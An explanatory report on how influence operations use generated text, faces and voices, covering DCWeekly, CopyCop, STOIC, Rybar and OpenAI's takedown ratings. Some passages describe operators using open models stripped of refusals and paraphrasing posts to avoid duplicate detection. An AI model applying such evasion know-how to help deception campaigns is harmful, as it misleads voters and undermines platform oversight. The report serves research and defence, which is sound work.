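California's AB 730, the only law that Tully and Foster named, is still in force. California enacted it in 2019 with an expiry date of 1 January 2023, and in 2022 the legislature extended it to the start of 2027. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026), which the governor signed on 19 September 2026, extends it again to 1 January 2031.

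The law forbids distributing, with actual malice, a deceptive image, recording or video of a candidate in the 60 days before an election with the aim of damaging the candidate's reputation or misleading voters. It exempts satire and anything that carries a notice saying it "has been manipulated". The candidate can ask a court to stop the distribution and can sue for damages, but must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence.

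The law concerns distribution, so it doesn't matter whether the fake came from a commercial service or a private model. The difficulty is finding someone to sue. A campaign consultant in Sacramento has an address and assets, but an anonymous operator in another country may have neither within a California court's reach. The law also excludes text, so it would cover a fake portrait or voice clip of a candidate but not the imitation troll posts.

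California's broader laws have fared worse in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The same month, the court found that AB 2839, which put stricter limits and labelling rules on deceptive election material, failed the test for restrictions on free speech, but it blocked enforcement only against the plaintiffs. An appeal was pending in June 2026, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed the case in *AB 686 (Berman)* (2026). The committee saw no reason to think the ruling endangered the older, narrower law.

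## Whether cheaper fakes have changed information operations

If a fake only has to be "good enough" for a few vocal users who are scrolling fast, an operator gains little by making it more realistic. It matters more that the fake is cheap and leaves fewer clues. Tully and Foster therefore looked at tactics that operators already used in 2020 and considered where a generated face, voice or post would save work or deprive investigators of a lead.

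### The cases from 2020

Fake accounts often use stolen profile photographs and can be exposed by anyone who finds the original, a risk that generated faces avoid. FireEye had already found such faces on large networks that pushed pro-China messages about the Hong Kong protests and COVID-19, and in an operation apparently meant to support officials in a region of Argentina. The operators of a pro-Cuban network took theirs from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that serves random StyleGAN2 portraits, and did not fully crop out the text box naming the software. Tully and Foster expected operators to go further by training a generator on photographs of a particular minority and using the resulting personas to incite hatred or violence.

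Tully and Foster's example for voice cloning was Distinguished Impersonator, an Iranian campaign. Its operators posed as journalists and asked real experts and politicians for recorded interviews that would advance Iran's political agenda. With cloned voices, the operators could have fabricated the interviews without contacting anyone.

Tully and Foster expected generated posts with varied wording to replace the copied posts that expose a network of accounts. A text generator could also write for well-developed personas like those in Ghostwriter, a campaign aligned with Russian security interests. Its operators broke into websites and used such personas to spread fabricated content.

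Tully and Foster also predicted that sponsors would hide behind public relations firms that buy in generated media.

The field evidence gave the forecast limited support. All the generated media in these operations were profile pictures, and the pro-Cuban ones came directly from a public website. For text and voice, Tully and Foster could cite only misuse outside information operations, such as mass submissions to US government comment websites and a voice-cloning fraud that cost $240,000. Text generation would also have been of limited help to Ghostwriter's operators, because it would not have given them access to other people's websites.

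### More articles, equally persuasive

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of what happens when an operation adopts AI. It analysed the 22,889 articles that DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site posing as an American news outlet, posted between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. Several articles included parts of the instructions given to the model, which showed that the operators had prompted it and not fine-tuned it.

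Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier part of the months before it, because the site had slowed shortly before the change and a simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the effect. They could not rule out other changes inside the operation, such as more staff or money.

AI also widened the choice of material, because a site could have a model add the right slant instead of looking for articles that already had it. DCWeekly began taking stories from Fox News and translating others from Russian state media, instructing the model to be cynical about NATO or to favour Republicans. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

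To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten from before the change and ten from after it. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim from 1 to 5. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible in both periods. The AI versions did about as well as the partisan journalism they replaced, though the test could have missed a small drop in persuasiveness.

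There is still reason to doubt that any of this mattered much. The survey participants had to read the articles, whereas ordinary internet users first have to come across them, and agreeing with an article a few minutes after reading it does not show that someone would change their vote. DCWeekly also had its biggest successes with invented stories, of which it helped to spread more than a dozen. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe the invented stories as carefully crafted and think that the mass of rewritten news mainly served as a backdrop. AI made it cheaper to look like a newspaper, which is useful to such an operation, but the study does not show that it made the invented stories spread further.

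### Open models and the CopyCop network

DCWeekly depended on an American company that could have closed its account. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites also known as Storm-1516, appears to have removed that dependence. In September 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* that the network had set up more than 300 sites that year. They included 94 aimed at Germany and at least 141 posing as French media. Some published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before.

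Recorded Future concluded that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely ran the sites with support from Russian military intelligence. It also thought the network was likely using uncensored versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model, on its own servers. One article included a model-generated message with a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, roughly the right date for Llama 3. In a television interview, Dougan's screen showed a script that called a program for running models locally. Dougan had also complained in public that Western models were poor at promoting Russian news.

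CopyCop probably did not fine-tune these models itself. The two most likely candidates are free downloads that other people had already fine-tuned to remove the tendency to refuse requests. Dougan said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune a model, but Recorded Future does not report that he succeeded. Even that plan differs from the 2020 demonstration, because it was meant to give a model a Russian point of view, not to imitate a person or evade a detector.

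A Chinese case shows more directly why an operator would want an open model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Other reports from the same user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and local copies of the Chinese open models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of these descriptions, but the figures come from the user's own reports.

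Operators who run open models can still be careless. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites and found leftover instructions or similar traces in 238 articles (about 9%) across 50 of the sites. Some had stray English in the French text, and in others the model's output described it as an expert with 30 years of experience. One article ended with a ten-point checklist in which the model listed instructions as completed, including ones to condemn Emmanuel Macron and Zelensky, praise Vladimir Putin and remove references to other media. The counts are approximate because the researchers searched with another language model and did not check its results against human labels.

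Recorded Future suspects that the prompts leaked partly because the models were uncensored, since removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions. That would be a disadvantage of avoiding commercial services. But DCWeekly also leaked its prompts while using GPT-3, so the simpler explanation is that nobody read the articles before they went online.

Icard and colleagues also tested which model had written the articles. Their method relies on the fact that language models, when asked to rewrite a text, tend to change machine-written text less than human text. As expected, all three suspected Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less than ordinary newspaper articles. But so did two models from the French company Mistral, and one of them showed a larger difference than any Llama model. The test supports machine authorship, but the evidence for Llama in particular comes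 mainly from Recorded Future.

Tully and Foster were therefore right that operators would turn to open models, but in the operations described here, private fine-tuning has mattered less than they expected. Most of these operators only wrote prompts, which by 2023 were enough to get a usable article in the desired tone. This record may be biased toward careless operators, who leak their prompts, and users of commercial services, whose providers log their account activity. A competent team with a privately fine-tuned model would leave neither kind of evidence.

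### Does varied wording help?

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested the prediction about repeated text on 1,200 people. They had ChatGPT paraphrase posts that real campaigns had copied across many accounts. The posts were about the supposedly stolen 2020 US election and a supposed plot behind COVID-19. The paraphrases had 44% more varied vocabulary and nearly the same meaning. Participants saw identical posts, paraphrased posts or unrelated control posts.

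Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in the false claims across the whole sample. Paraphrased posts did make people think that more of the public agreed with the broad story, by 1.7 points on the study's scale compared with the control group. Identical posts raised this estimate by 1.2 points, which was not significant. The half-point gap between the two was also far from significant, so the results don't show that paraphrasing works better than copying. Participants were also no less likely to think that whoever wrote the paraphrased posts was trying to persuade them. Identical posts did make people less willing to share than control posts, while paraphrased ones had no significant effect, so varied wording may at least avoid putting readers off. In an unplanned exploratory analysis, paraphrased posts increased belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among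 Democrats.

The larger benefit is probably avoiding detection, which Tully and Foster had emphasised. Platforms can search for duplicate posts, and X has said that it would suppress them. After DCWeekly adopted AI, searches for its sentences no longer led to the original stories, though Wack and colleagues could still trace many of its articles to their sources by their facts, quotations and pictures. CopyCop was less effective at using AI to avoid duplication. In the French collection, nearly 10% of articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in the mainstream press, even after Icard and colleagues had removed exact duplicates. An investigator who finds one such site can still use its text to find others.

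### Faces and voices since 2020

Generated profile pictures became routine, and the tools improved. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, traces the move from StyleGAN-type face generators to diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image that matches a written description. An operator can now ask for a person of a given age and ethnicity in front of a given landmark. This gives operators most of what Tully and Foster expected them to get by fine-tuning a model on photographs of a target group, and they don't have to train anything.

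Some habits have not changed. Fake accounts supporting a pro-Russian party in Moldova used portraits that still had the image generator DALL-E 2's watermark in the corner, much like the pro-Cuban network's text box. In another network of more than 100 accounts, the same invented men appeared on several profiles with slight variations.

Operators also still steal photographs, although a generated face costs almost nothing. OpenAI's February 2026 report covers a likely Russian operation that published articles in African media under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin, whose portrait matched a photograph of a law student in St Petersburg. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the website of the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community, used a photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry for a supposed migration expert,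 and 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from work published elsewhere. The institute rejects the suggestion that it is not a legitimate think tank, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026).

Information operations now use cloned voices too, though in a different role from the one Tully and Foster described. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload took genuine news videos and added footage narrated in what was probably a clone of the real journalist's voice. The campaign used the voice to borrow the news organisation's credibility, as it had long done with logos and branding.

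Operators also still contact real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used invented journalists, as Distinguished Impersonator had. Its operators placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Tully and Foster saw such contact mainly as a risk that synthetic media could remove, but an editor who accepts an article also provides an audience, which a fabricated recording does not.

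### Hired firms

The network with the recurring faces was part of a campaign by STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, and its accounts posed as Americans and Canadians. The campaign closely fits the outsourcing prediction, but outsourcing did not conceal the sponsor for long. Researchers identified the campaign in early 2024, Meta and OpenAI later named the firm, and journalists then found that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for it.

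Other commercial cases are less certain. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) found that a Russian operation looked like the work of a marketing company. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* described leaked documents that appear to show the Chinese company GoLaxy using DeepSeek's open model to create personas that adapt to their audience. Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denies the claims. An investigator at the security firm Alethea told Axios that generative AI had made entry cheap enough for many more firms to offer such services.

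A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had ChatGPT translate a sales pitch for services that included running social media accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Proposals for Africa included recruiting local agents and organising large events, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Machine-written posts would probably be a small part of that budget. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that any of these plans had gone ahead.

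Exposed campaigns are poor evidence of how well outsourcing hides a sponsor, because nobody can count the campaigns that remain hidden. The STOIC case shows only that hiring a firm does not guarantee the sponsor will stay hidden.

### Distribution

One of Rybar's users generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful had over 150,000 views and was posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. The tweets differed in wording, so this was not a controlled test, but such a large gap is hard to explain by anything except audience size.

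OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. In Category 3, the content has reached several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4, mainstream media have picked it up. The table gives OpenAI's ratings for five operations from 2026.

| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | How the operation sought an audience | Rating |
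|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute | Posts promoting its website | Social media accounts, mostly with few views | Low 3 |
| Rybar | Translations, posts and comments | Large X and Telegram accounts | High 3 |
| "Trolling Stone", defending a Russian alleged cult leader held in Argentina | Comments and articles | Fake accounts and regional news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", the source of the Godsin articles | Articles and posts about Africa | Facebook pages and African news sites | Low 4 |
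| "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America | Reports to superiors | A front research centre with real employees | 5 |

"Trolling Stone" and "No Bell" achieved little on social media and owe their ratings to articles in real news outlets. "Dark Clark" is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that generated content drives success. Bot Mutiny reports that it was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models for campaign content. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. But much of what the research centre published was original work by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

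OpenAI sells the technology and has an interest in finding that it makes little difference. Google has the same interest and reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. It saw operators use its models for research, writing and translation, but had not found the resulting content online and knew of no "breakthrough capabilities" for information operations. Recorded Future, which does not sell these models, rates CopyCop's impact as significant, with stories that routinely reach Category 3 or 4. But it agrees with OpenAI that distribution is important. Pro-Russian influencers spread the stories, and of 35 new American sites, only six had carried an original CopyCop story or been mentioned on social media, while the other 29 were republishing rewritten news.

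Hwang expected roughly this when he doubted that a shortage of convincing fakes was holding operations back. AI may yet make distribution easier as well. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write code that automates logins and interactions on several social media platforms. Such code lets a small team run more accounts, but the team still has to attract followers to each new one.
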